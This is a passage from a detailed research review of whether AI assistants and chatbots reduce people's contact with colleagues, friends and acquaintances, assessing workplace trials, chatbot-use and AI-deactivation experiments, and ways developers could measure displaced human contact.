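| Task in the scenario | Fall in intention to seek help when AI was involved |
|---|---|
| Coming up with ideas | 0.41 |
| Getting feedback on the work | 0.26 |
| Getting reassurance | 0.17 (not significant) |
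| Looking up information | 0.12 (not significant) |

Factual questions are the easiest for an assistant to answer, yet they showed the smallest fall, perhaps partly because people already avoided taking them to colleagues. Looking up information had the lowest help-seeking scores of the four tasks, and some participants said they did not want to bother anyone with factual questions. Web search may have displaced many of these conversations before assistants existed.

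Intentions to seek help were also 0.31 points lower when people used AI privately than when they used it in a workspace their colleagues could see. Half of the AI scenarios were private and half were shared, so these figures imply a fall of about 0.39 points with private use and 0.09 with shared use. Participants explained that a colleague who could see the conversation would need less background and would know that they had already tried to solve the problem. Chow and colleagues warn that sharing could also burden the colleague with reading a long exchange before helping.

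The experiment measured intentions, and people may behave differently with a real deadline and a real colleague. The scenarios described the colleagues as peers the participant already worked with, and the researchers did not vary how close the two were. The results therefore support the claim that people move requests to AI, but they do not test whether weak ties, such as acquaintances, lose the most.

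### An assistant that brought colleagues together

A field experiment had the opposite result. Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. They randomly chose some teams to receive an assistant customised with the firm's knowledge, while the others worked as usual. After three months, employees with the assistant were significantly more central in the firm's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks, meaning they had more connections and exchanged knowledge more often.

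The researchers suggest two reasons. The assistant may save time that people then spend working together, and it may make each user more worth consulting. Specialists gained more than generalists as sources of knowledge, while generalists gained most in the number of projects completed. Another version of the paper, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, identifies the specialists as technical support staff and the generalists as sales staff.

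This is the strongest evidence against a general loss of contact, because the researchers assigned the assistant at random and measured networks rather than opinions. They could not rule out that part of the gain came from people in teams without the assistant going to colleagues who had it, much as students asked a friend who then asked ChatGPT. That part of the gain would disappear once everyone had the assistant. Three months is also too short to show whether the new connections last.

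### Less time on email, as many replies

A much larger trial found little change in either direction. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for up to six months between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. Microsoft ran the study and had records of what workers did in its programs, but not of what they wrote or said.

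Workers with Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from an average of nearly 12, and those who used it in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer. But they replied to about as many email conversations as before, 13.6 a week, and spent as much time in meetings. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 2% in conversations replied to. A researcher who measured contact by hours on email would have wrongly reported a large decline.

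The trial was poorly suited to detecting displacement by function because it counted replies to emails that other people had sent. If someone with Copilot stopped emailing a colleague to ask a question, only the colleague's count would fall, and few of the colleagues were in the trial. Because firms had few licences, the typical participant had only one close coworker with Copilot, so most of the people sending questions were still working without it.

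Dillon and colleagues also had data from before the trial on how many different people each participant emailed and met one to one. They used these numbers to compare the two groups and to predict who would use Copilot, but they did not report whether the numbers changed afterwards, which would have been the most useful result for anyone interested in lost ties.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that an assistant with company knowledge leads people to colleagues, while a general chatbot replaces them. A tool that can search a firm's past projects may show who worked on something similar, giving the user a reason to contact them. The evidence for this is weak. In the scenarios, intentions to seek help did not differ significantly between an assistant with company knowledge and a general one (a difference of 0.03 points). Copilot, which could search a worker's emails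 and documents, did not change replies or meetings. But the scenarios asked about a colleague the participant already knew, so they could not test whether an assistant helps people find someone new.

The difference between a single request and a relationship probably explains more. Suppose someone asks a colleague for help with five of their ten tasks each month. With an assistant, they finish fifteen tasks and ask the colleague about only four in ten. They are less likely to ask about any one task, as in the scenarios, but they make six requests a month instead of five. The sales staff in the field experiment completed more projects, which fits this pattern.

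The freelance developers on GitHub also produced more, but they interacted with fewer people. A firm puts its employees on shared projects and in the same meetings, so they may well spend the time they save doing more work with each other. Freelancers have to arrange most of their contact themselves, as people do outside work.

None of the workplace experiments measures relationships outside the firm. Suppose Owen's employer gives him the assistant. After three months he works with four more colleagues, and a researcher who maps the firm's network records a gain. In the same spring he asks the assistant about his tax return instead of ringing the former colleague who used to help him. This change does not appear on the researcher's map because the former colleague works elsewhere. Freeland Fisher's argument is about the people someone can still turn to after leaving a job, and neither the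 field experiment nor the Copilot trial measured those relationships.

A trial due to end in February 2027 should show whether people act on the intentions they reported in the scenarios. De Stefano and Oseguera (2026), in *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, plan to hire 330 workers through Upwork to complete a real task, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Workers can also consult a supervisor who has firm-specific information. The researchers will log how often, at what stage, and about what workers consult each other and the supervisor.

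The trial can reliably detect differences of 0.40 standard deviations or more. The average fall in the scenarios was about a third of a standard deviation, so the trial could miss an effect of that size. The workers in each pair will also have been hired for a single task, so the results will cover requests for help but not what happens to a relationship when the requests stop.

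## 2025 and 2026: trials that added or removed AI and measured human contact

The workplace trials recorded contact between colleagues but not employees' social lives outside work. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers asked people about their wider social lives. Some assigned volunteers to talk to a chatbot every day, and a Stanford-led team paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI. The assigned periods lasted two to four weeks, which is too short to show that a relationship has ended but long enough to show whether people see less of each other while they use AI.

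### Assigning daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people (with the Lubben scale), emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

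The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Participants who used the chatbot more did consistently worse and socialised less. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the random assignment tested whether voice and topic matter, not whether using a chatbot reduces contact. Participants decided how long to talk, so, as in HomeNet, something else may have both reduced their contact with people and led them to use the chatbot more.

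Guingrich and Graziano (2025) report in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the average participant became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. They point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the same changes might have happened without one.

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and did their task on 6.6 days a week on average. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their relationships and social lives, or in how they thought the task had affected those relationships.

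Only 155 people finished, 78 with the chatbot and 77 with the games. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed effects several times larger than those that bigger trials later reported. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to than the games group after one and two weeks, but not after three. If that result is real, the chatbot might have temporarily made people miss other people.

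People who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had helped their relationships with family and friends more, but they scored no differently on social health. This is another reason not to rely on people's own judgement of how a technology has affected their social lives.

### The French experiment

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran a much larger trial. They asked half of a sample of French adults to talk to an AI tool of their choice about their personal lives at least once a day for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The sample had 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in the *Fortune* article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

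The researchers published two rival predictions beforehand in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026). Talking to AI might help people cope and so strengthen their relationships, or it might partly replace human company, so that people saw each other less. The results favoured the second prediction. People assigned to the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family, although they found the conversations pleasant.

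This trial is the strongest evidence that assigning people to use AI can reduce their contact with others, because it was large and had a comparison group without the task. But a sample this size can detect effects that few participants would notice. According to the trial's plan, even 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own meals, meetings and number of days with a conversation.

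The conversations could be as short as participants liked, so they probably did not take up enough time to replace many dinners. Fréget suggested to *Fortune* that talking to AI may sometimes feed a grievance or prolong brooding, which would leave someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. If so, a daily diary might have had the same effect. The trial had no group that reflected on their lives without AI, so the researchers could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of dwelling on personal problems every day.

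UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on a two-week trial in which students texted a chatbot, texted another student they did not know, or kept a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards. They were also the most likely to keep up the routine once the study ended, which suggests some of the pairs became acquaintances. The trial shows that the new ties Freeland Fisher worries about can ease loneliness, but it did not measure whether students who texted a chatbot met fewer people.

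The French participants used ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT the way people use companion chatbots, to talk about feelings, goals and worries. People would otherwise mostly take these subjects to those close to them, so the trial tests whether assistants weaken close ties. It provides little evidence about the effects of asking assistants practical questions, such as what to do about tomato blight.

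### Following users for a year

Two studies followed people for about a year without assigning them to any condition. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Participants answered four times over the year, so the researchers could check whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

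The result depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who began using chatbots more for company later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The broader measure is more stable, so it may miss short-lived effects that the single question picks up, but the single question may equally have picked up passing moods that have little to do with people's relationships.

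Knowing which change came first helps, but it does not establish the cause. A woman whose marriage ends in March might start talking to a chatbot in April and feel loneliest in July, once the practical arrangements are over. Her answers would show chatbot use rising before loneliness, although the divorce caused both.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or shared more personal information with them spent less time with others in person. The differences were modest (standardised coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17). People who spent less time with others also reported lower well-being.

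Zhang and colleagues describe this as consistent with displacement. But they measured chatbot use and in-person time in the same survey, so the result is equally consistent with lonely people turning to chatbots. They had no earlier figure for in-person time, so they could not check whether it had fallen. People who used chatbots intensively at first tended to still do so a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not answer the second survey, and people whose social lives had changed most may have been among them.

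Some studies that journalists present as evidence of lost social ties did not measure contact. Petrova (2026), in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*, describes two experiments with 167 and 350 students. The students imagined talking to a chatbot and rated how connected to others they thought they would feel.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran the trial that bears most directly on conversational assistants. The team included Robert Kraut, who also worked on the HomeNet trial. Participants already used ChatGPT, and 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

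The team recruited 625 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. All had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. As in the Facebook experiments, the researchers paid people to stop and compared them with others who had been equally willing. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. The one-day break was meant to make the two groups' expectations more alike and to discourage people in the comparison group from dropping out.

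A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome. It also checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes those on a phone, so participants could not secretly use ChatGPT on another device. They could have used other assistants on their phones, and the researchers would have known only if participants admitted it. Participants filled in five surveys and eleven short daily questionnaires, then another survey two weeks after the trial ended.

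The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support (Lubben scale) | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| People interacted with each day | +0.15 | Yes |
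| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No, though the gap grew significantly over the two weeks |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

An effect of 0.10 is small. If the groups had started level, a random person from the group without AI would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if AI had no effect. For in-person interaction, the figure is about 55. Giving up AI did not significantly change participants' mood or general well-being.

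The gap in the number of people met each day also widened over the two weeks. This would make sense if people gradually found new occasions for contact, as questions came up that they would have asked ChatGPT. If participants had wanted to please the researchers, they would more probably have reported higher contact from the first day, and would probably have reported better moods as well.

### What participants did instead

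At the end, the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed. Of the answers, 41.5% described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a change for the worse or mixed changes. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. That is about 20 people, if everyone who finished answered the question.

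This is direct evidence of displacement by function, but it comes from few people. The true share may well be higher, because the question was about social interaction in general, and someone who asked a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet might not count that as social interaction. In 9.2% of the answers, people said they had more free time or fewer distractions, which fits displacement by time. Others said they had sought more conversation (18.8%) or felt more present when talking to people (8.5%). These answers are weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because nobody knows how many people in the one-day group would have described similar changes.

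The researchers also tested whether seeing people more explained why participants felt less lonely. Those who were spending more time socialising after one week, or were more satisfied with their socialising, tended to be less lonely at the end. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They had not randomly assigned anyone to socialise, and feeling less lonely may lead people to go out more.

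### After the two weeks

Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was somewhat larger (−0.16). Participants from the 14-day group also said they were using AI less than the others. ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. People may have cut down on other assistants, or only felt they were using AI less.

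The follow-up survey did not ask about contact with other people, so if the improvement in loneliness was real, the researchers could not tell whether participants had kept up the conversations they had started or had simply gone on feeling better for a while. Only 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the one-day group answered this survey, so differences in who dropped out could bias its results more than any others in the trial.

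### Dropout, pay and self-report

Unequal dropout is also a problem for the main results. By the end of the two weeks, 85.9% of the people assigned to give up AI for 14 days were still taking part, compared with 74.3% of those assigned to give it up for one day. Money probably explains much of the gap. Everyone could earn $22.25 for the surveys, but the bonus for staying off AI was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day.

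Unequal dropout could bias the result in either direction. If the one-day participants with the busiest social lives were the most likely to drop out, those who remained would look lonelier, and giving up AI would seem to help more than it did. By a rough calculation, if the one-day group had kept as many people as the other, about one in seven of its finishers would have been people who actually dropped out. To cancel the whole difference in loneliness, those people would have had to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations more than the rest of their group, which is unlikely. But an extra 0.08 standard deviations would be enough to make the difference statistically insignificant. The researchers' own check, which gives more weight to finishers who resemble those who left, produced effects of a similar size, though it can correct only for differences that the surveys recorded.

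The loneliness result is also fragile because the team planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the one it found. The team had also planned to compare the first survey with the last, but its main analysis uses all five. Using all five makes better use of the data and gave estimates similar to those from a version of the planned method, but choosing an analysis after the fact gives researchers more chances to find a significant result.

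Imperfect compliance probably made the effects look smaller. Among those who finished, 81.4% of the 14-day group and 91.6% of the one-day group avoided AI for their whole assigned period. Participants who used AI during that period still counted in their assigned group, which dilutes the difference between the groups.

Self-report is harder to judge. Participants knew they had given up AI, and many probably guessed that the researchers expected this to affect their social lives. The daily questions covered a single day, so memory was less of a problem than in a survey about the past six months, but nobody checked the answers against phone records or location data.

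As in the Facebook trial, the results apply only to people willing to take the payment. People who could not do their jobs without an assistant would have refused, and people with few others to ask might have too. A grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants, but OpenAI had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

### Which kind of heavy use matters

"Heavy use" can mean many minutes a day, a long habit, or a large share of a person's needs. The Stanford trial is the only one of these studies that compared the first two in a randomised design. How many minutes a day people had used AI before the trial made no difference to how much less lonely they became without it (a coefficient of 0.002), but loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (−0.109). If the researchers measured account length in standard deviations, as they did their other variables, the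 estimated effect would be about −0.21, twice the average effect, for someone one standard deviation above the average account length, and almost zero for someone one standard deviation below.

This fits the idea that people gradually stop asking each other things. A woman who has asked ChatGPT five short questions a day for three years may have stopped consulting a neighbour, a cousin and two colleagues. A man who started using it last month, and writes code with it for two hours a day, may not have stopped consulting anyone yet, though he would count as the heavier user in a study that measured minutes.

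The evidence for this is still thin. The researchers did not assign how long people had used AI, and those with the oldest accounts were early adopters, who may have been younger, more technical or more likely to work from home. Giving up AI might have affected them more for any of those reasons. Zhao and colleagues report the difference only for loneliness, not for contact, so it does not show that long-standing users had more conversations to regain.

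The result for minutes may also be misleading. Participants estimated their own daily use, and in HomeNet's second study such estimates matched the logs poorly. Such errors hide real differences. Account age is less prone to them, because most people can say roughly when they opened an account. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the researchers could not compare frequent users with people who hardly used it.

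In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who talked to the chatbot for longer did worse, but this could reflect the kind of people who talk for longer rather than an effect of the time itself. The French trial suggests that the purpose of use matters too, since one brief conversation a day about personal matters changed how lonely people felt.

None of these studies measured the share of someone's needs that AI handles. Zhang and colleagues came closest, asking how far chatbots had become part of everyday life. But their participants used Character.AI, and a chatbot can take up much of someone's evening without answering any question they used to take to a friend.

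### Which ties the outcomes could register

Every trial and panel either left acquaintances out of its questions or counted them together with everyone else. The table applies each study's measures to Ruth, who lost three of the five people closest to her, and to Owen, who lost three acquaintances.

| Study | What it measured about other people | Would it register Ruth's losses? | Would it register Owen's? |
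|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Relatives and friends, on the Lubben scale | Yes | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Satisfaction with relatives, friends and social life | Probably, if she became less satisfied | No |
| Fréget and colleagues | Meals alone, meetings with friends and close others, having anyone to rely on | Only if she used to see them most weeks | No |
| Folk and Dunn | Feelings of isolation and connection | Only if she felt more isolated | No |
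| Zhang and colleagues | Time spent with people in person | Only if the hours fell | Hardly |
| Zhao and colleagues | The Lubben scale, in-person interaction and people met each day | Yes | Only if he would have met them during the two weeks |

The French *Questionnaire* could miss large changes in people's social networks. It asked on how many of the past seven days respondents had got together with friends or people close to them from outside the household, and whether there was anyone they could rely on in need. Ruth could lose three of her five confidants and still truthfully answer yes to the second question. Owen's three were neither close to him nor people he saw most weeks. The questionnaire also asked about lunches alone, which might have shown people seeing less of their coworkers, but the increase that Fréget and colleagues highlight is in eating dinner alone, a meal people mostly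 share with a partner, family or friends.

In interviews on the first and last days, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants about their relationships with acquaintances and people at work. But their scales had no items about these relationships, and the results they report on relationships come from the scales.

Of the measures in the Stanford trial, the daily count is the one that contact with acquaintances could most easily have changed. One extra person a day might have been a neighbour, a cashier or a brother, and participants were not asked which. Like a short contact diary, the count could also miss people seen rarely. If Owen sees the man from the allotments once a month, the trial had about an even chance of including a meeting. It would have missed his yearly call to his former colleague even if he had made it during the trial, because the researchers counted only people he met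 in person. The increase in social support is also hard to attribute to a type of tie. Few people make a new confidant in two weeks, so participants had probably heard from more of their existing friends and relatives, or felt closer to them.

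## What developers can learn from usage data

The trials of 2025 and 2026 relied mostly on participants' own reports of a few weeks of their social lives. The companies that run assistants have records of far more people over far longer periods. Those records contain what each person asked and how the assistant replied, but not whether the exchange replaced a conversation with someone else. If Owen asks an assistant about his tax return instead of ringing a former colleague as he used to, the company has no record of that change, and it cannot distinguish him from someone who has always done their tax return alone.

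### Counting conversations without reading them

People tell assistants private things, so companies have looked for ways to count what users ask without anyone reading the messages. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar answers and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then gives each remaining group a title and description, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private information.

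The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The privacy protection is not absolute, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how private information could be extracted from such summaries.

Clio's main drawback for studying lost contact is that it describes groups of conversations, not changes in one person's habits. The published results also exclude business accounts, which would contain many of the questions people once asked colleagues. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio covers only conversations, not what people do afterwards.

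OpenAI also used automated classifiers in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). According to the HBS AI Institute, the sample was about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and no researcher saw users' messages. (OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million.) In the study's breakdown, cited by Zhao and colleagues, practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, seeking information 24.4%, writing 23.9%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

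The last figure is good evidence that few people use ChatGPT mainly as a companion, but it does little to show that ChatGPT doesn't affect people's relationships. For example, a question about tomato blight counts as practical guidance, but asking ChatGPT may still replace a chat with a neighbour.

### Joining logs to a survey

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) connected logs to survey answers in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. OpenAI ran classifiers on over 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as users seeking comfort or calling the chatbot a friend. It also showed some users an 11-question pop-up survey and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from especially heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature and 2,333 from a random sample of people who used it.

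The researchers compared survey answers with conversations for only about 400 people, because they limited this analysis to respondents who used ChatGPT heavily and wrote mostly in English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues in their conversations, so the two sources were broadly consistent.

The survey's last question, the closest to the subject of lost contact, asked whether using ChatGPT had decreased, increased or not changed people's desire to interact with others. But a person's desire for company can stay the same even if they stop calling a colleague with tax questions. Respondents also chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although the voice feature was at first available only on phones.

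People entered the heavy-user group on a day when they were among the 1,000 who sent the most voice messages. Their use would probably have fallen afterwards regardless of ChatGPT's effect on them, just as HomeNet's unusually sociable families could be expected to lose some contacts. A company that tracks its heaviest users could mistake such a drop for a loss of interest or the success of a new safety feature.

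### The type of request

Companies already sort requests by type, so the easiest sign of lost contact for them to track is a change in how often people make requests they might otherwise take to someone they know. A company would first need evidence from outside its logs about which types of request those are. In scenarios that Chow and colleagues gave office workers, using AI reduced their intention to ask a colleague most when the task was coming up with ideas and least when it was looking up facts. The company could then use a classifier to count each type of request and give more weight to brainstorming than to factual questions.

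Real requests are harder to classify than scenarios. In the scenarios, a worker who wanted reassurance told the assistant they were second-guessing their view, while one who wanted feedback asked it to check a draft's clarity, organisation and completeness. A real user who pastes in a draft and types "is this OK?" could want reassurance or feedback.

Long conversations are also more likely to be counted by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and the company counts a conversation if any message in it is flagged. It would wrongly count about 5% of conversations with five messages and 39% of those with fifty. Phang and colleagues noticed this problem in their trial data and corrected for it. The heaviest users' scores then fell relative to everyone else's, though the overall pattern stayed similar.

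Even a perfect count of people's questions shows only what they asked, not whether the assistant replaced someone they would have asked. A rise in legal questions could come from people who used to ask a cousin or from people who never had anyone to ask.

### Asking what the user would otherwise have done

A company can ask users about the conversations they might have had with other people instead of the assistant. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a small precedent. In this diary study, ten frequent users in South Korea tried to go without AI chatbots for four working days. They wrote an entry when they felt the urge to use one, and the researchers asked how they had done the task, or would do it, without AI. Some asked other people, while others searched the web, put the task off or gave up on it.

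One student avoided asking people because he feared being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. When he did get human help, he found it more useful than the chatbot's. The study is too small to show how common these reactions are, but it suggests which answers a survey should offer.

A company could choose users at random and then pick one recent conversation from each. If it chose conversations at random instead, someone with 200 a week would be ten times as likely to be asked as someone with 20. As soon as the conversation ended, the user would see a question: without any AI, would you have searched the web, worked it out alone, asked someone, paid a professional or left it? Anyone who chose "asked someone" would then say how close they are to that person.

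The answers are guesses about something that did not happen. People may say they would have asked a friend because it sounds sociable, or leave the friend out because asking now seems a nuisance. Long-term users are a particular problem. After three years with an assistant, the gardener may no longer think of the neighbour and may choose "searched the web", so the measured loss would shrink as the habit of asking people disappeared. Asking new users in their first weeks, and again a year later, would help to show how much their answers change.

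The question could also change what it measures by reminding people of someone they have not spoken to lately. In the Japanese phone experiment, such reminders led people to contact more of their weak ties. Each user should therefore see the question rarely.

### An invented example

Suppose a company asks 1,000 users, who average 20 conversations a week with its assistant, how many of those conversations they would otherwise have had with a person, and with whom. They say 12%, and that 70% of those would have been with an acquaintance or colleague they are not close to.

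| | Calculation | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that would have gone to a person | 20 × 12% | 2.4 |
| To an acquaintance or colleague | 2.4 × 70% | 1.7 |
| To someone close | 2.4 × 30% | 0.7 |

The average user would make about 1.7 fewer requests a week to acquaintances and colleagues, or 87 a year. With 1,000 answers, sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.0 a week. Inaccurate answers could matter more. If half of those who said they would have asked someone would really have searched the web, the figure would be 0.8. The estimate may also be too high because several conversations with an assistant can replace a single request, as when someone asks three times about the same leaking tap.

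The company would not know how many requests people still make to each other. The assistant has taken about 17% of a user's requests if the user still asks acquaintances and colleagues for something eight times a week, but 63% if the user now asks them only once a week.

The figure of 87 a year also doesn't show how many relationships are affected. Relationships with two colleagues at neighbouring desks would probably survive the loss of all 87 requests, but if the requests would have gone to 40 acquaintances, about twice a year each, they might have been the only reason to talk to some of them.

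### Whether the assistant suggests a person

An assistant can answer a question and also suggest a person to ask. A company can measure how often this happens without knowing anything about the user's social life. Fang and colleagues used classifiers to check whether a reply suggested activities with real people, reminded users of the importance of human connection, or suggested avoiding others. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour by assistants, includes one for failing to encourage human relationships. It applies only when the user shows signs such as loneliness, dependence on the AI or conflict with friends or family, so it doesn't cover ordinary questions.

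A company could select ordinary conversations in which another person might help, such as those about gardening, moving to a new town or a decision at work. A classifier would then check whether the assistant suggested someone suitable to ask. It should distinguish specific suggestions, such as asking whoever wrote the code, from stock phrases such as "consult a professional", which do little to help users make or keep acquaintances. People would need to check a sample of the classifier's decisions, using chats that users had agreed to share.

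The number of times an assistant suggests contacting someone measures the assistant's behaviour, not the user's. A user with a gardening question may ignore the suggestion to ask a neighbour. Some suggestions are also unwelcome or unsafe, for example if the obvious person to ask about a problem at work is the manager causing it. Asking users a week later whether they had contacted anyone would be more informative than counting suggestions.

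### Launches and outages

If a company releases a feature to some users months before others, it can compare the two groups while only one has it. The comparison is most reliable when the company decides the order at random. If paying customers get the feature first, any difference in their contact with other people may reflect existing differences between paying and non-paying customers. The company also needs to measure contact that happens outside the assistant. Microsoft could count emails and meetings in its Copilot trial, but most developers would have to survey both groups.

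Even when a company randomly chooses which users get a feature, it can underestimate the effect if the other users get the feature's answers through friends who have it. These tests also raise an ethical problem, because companies often test features on users without telling them. Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose to take part. Tests of whether a feature reduces contact with friends seem similar enough to deserve the same rule.

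Launches are harder to interpret when their order isn't random. Ibrahim and Zaki list earlier studies that reported falls in online posting of 2.6% to 25% after ChatGPT's release, but their own comparison found no decline in requests for advice on Reddit. They also tested their method on dates when nothing had launched, a check any company could copy. If the method shows an "effect" on those dates too, it is probably picking up an existing trend.

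Users cannot plan around outages, so a company with access to workplace messages could, in principle, check whether people send colleagues more questions while the assistant is down. But an outage of a few hours mostly shows how people act when they expect the service back soon. Participants in the diary study postponed tasks, lowered their standards or gave up, and these reactions would make it seem that the assistant had replaced few conversations.

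An outage may also affect more than one service. Oh and colleagues mention the November 2025 failure at Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic. The failure disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. If people posted fewer questions on a forum that day, it might be because the forum itself was down.

### Who donates their chats

Researchers outside the companies can ask users to donate their chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people obtained theirs under the right of access in the European Union's data protection law and donated them. Researchers can also ask donors about their relationships, which a company working from its logs alone cannot do. However, most people decline to donate, and those who agree differ from those who decline.

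Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that people who donate their chats differ from other users. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, they surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, of whom 237 (21%) donated their chats. The supplement to the journal version compares the donors with the other respondents. Single people had about 50% higher odds of donating. People who had used the chatbots for longer, or told them more about themselves, were also more likely to donate, and people with higher well-being were less likely. Social network size made no significant difference.

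The supplement's text describes donors as more intensive users, but the coefficient of −0.57 in its table would mean they are less intensive. Until the team resolves this discrepancy, it is unclear whether the donated chats over-represent or under-represent heavy users.

The team adjusted for selection with a Heckman model, which corrects the results for how likely each person was to donate. But the model estimates that likelihood only from length of use, gender, age and being single. It leaves out self-disclosure, intensity and well-being, all of which predicted donation.

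Developers can use donated chats to correct what people report about their own use. Only 11.8% of the survey respondents chose companionship as their main use, yet 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. One conversation is a lenient threshold, and some of these conversations would have been role-play because the site is built around fictional characters.

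Following people over time requires repeated donations, which shrinks the sample further. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 eligible people completed a study and donated their ChatGPT histories. When the researchers contacted the 767 again, 425 supplied a history. Those 425 were 15% of the 2,884, and they probably didn't include anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT.

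### People who never agreed to take part

Donated chat histories can contain private information about other people as well as the donor. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined a public collection of chats and found that users had disclosed identifiable information about themselves and others. Suppose Chloe tells Ana that she is ill, and Ana asks an assistant how to support her. If Ana later donates her chats, Chloe's illness becomes part of the research data without Chloe's knowledge.

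Ana's consent does not settle whether researchers should use what Chloe told her. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) discusses donated chats in terms of "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. Chloe was speaking to a friend, not a university. The study's donors could not have their histories deleted afterwards, because the researchers kept no link between donors and their data. Chloe would have even less control, since nobody would have told her the data existed.

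Processing chats on the donor's own computer reduces the privacy risk. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a script removed names, email addresses and other personal details before participants uploaded anything. But a phrase such as "my neighbour who runs the village bakery" can identify someone even without a name. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used 1,057 donated histories to study what anonymized logs can still reveal.

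Researchers studying relationships also need to know whether two questions concern the same person. If a script deletes every name, ten mentions of Farida look like mentions of ten different people. The script could instead replace each name with a code, and users could mark on their own computers how close they are to each person. Software there could then count the conversations and send only the totals, so the text of the chats would never leave the users' computers. However, researchers could not go back to the chats to check the software's mistakes.

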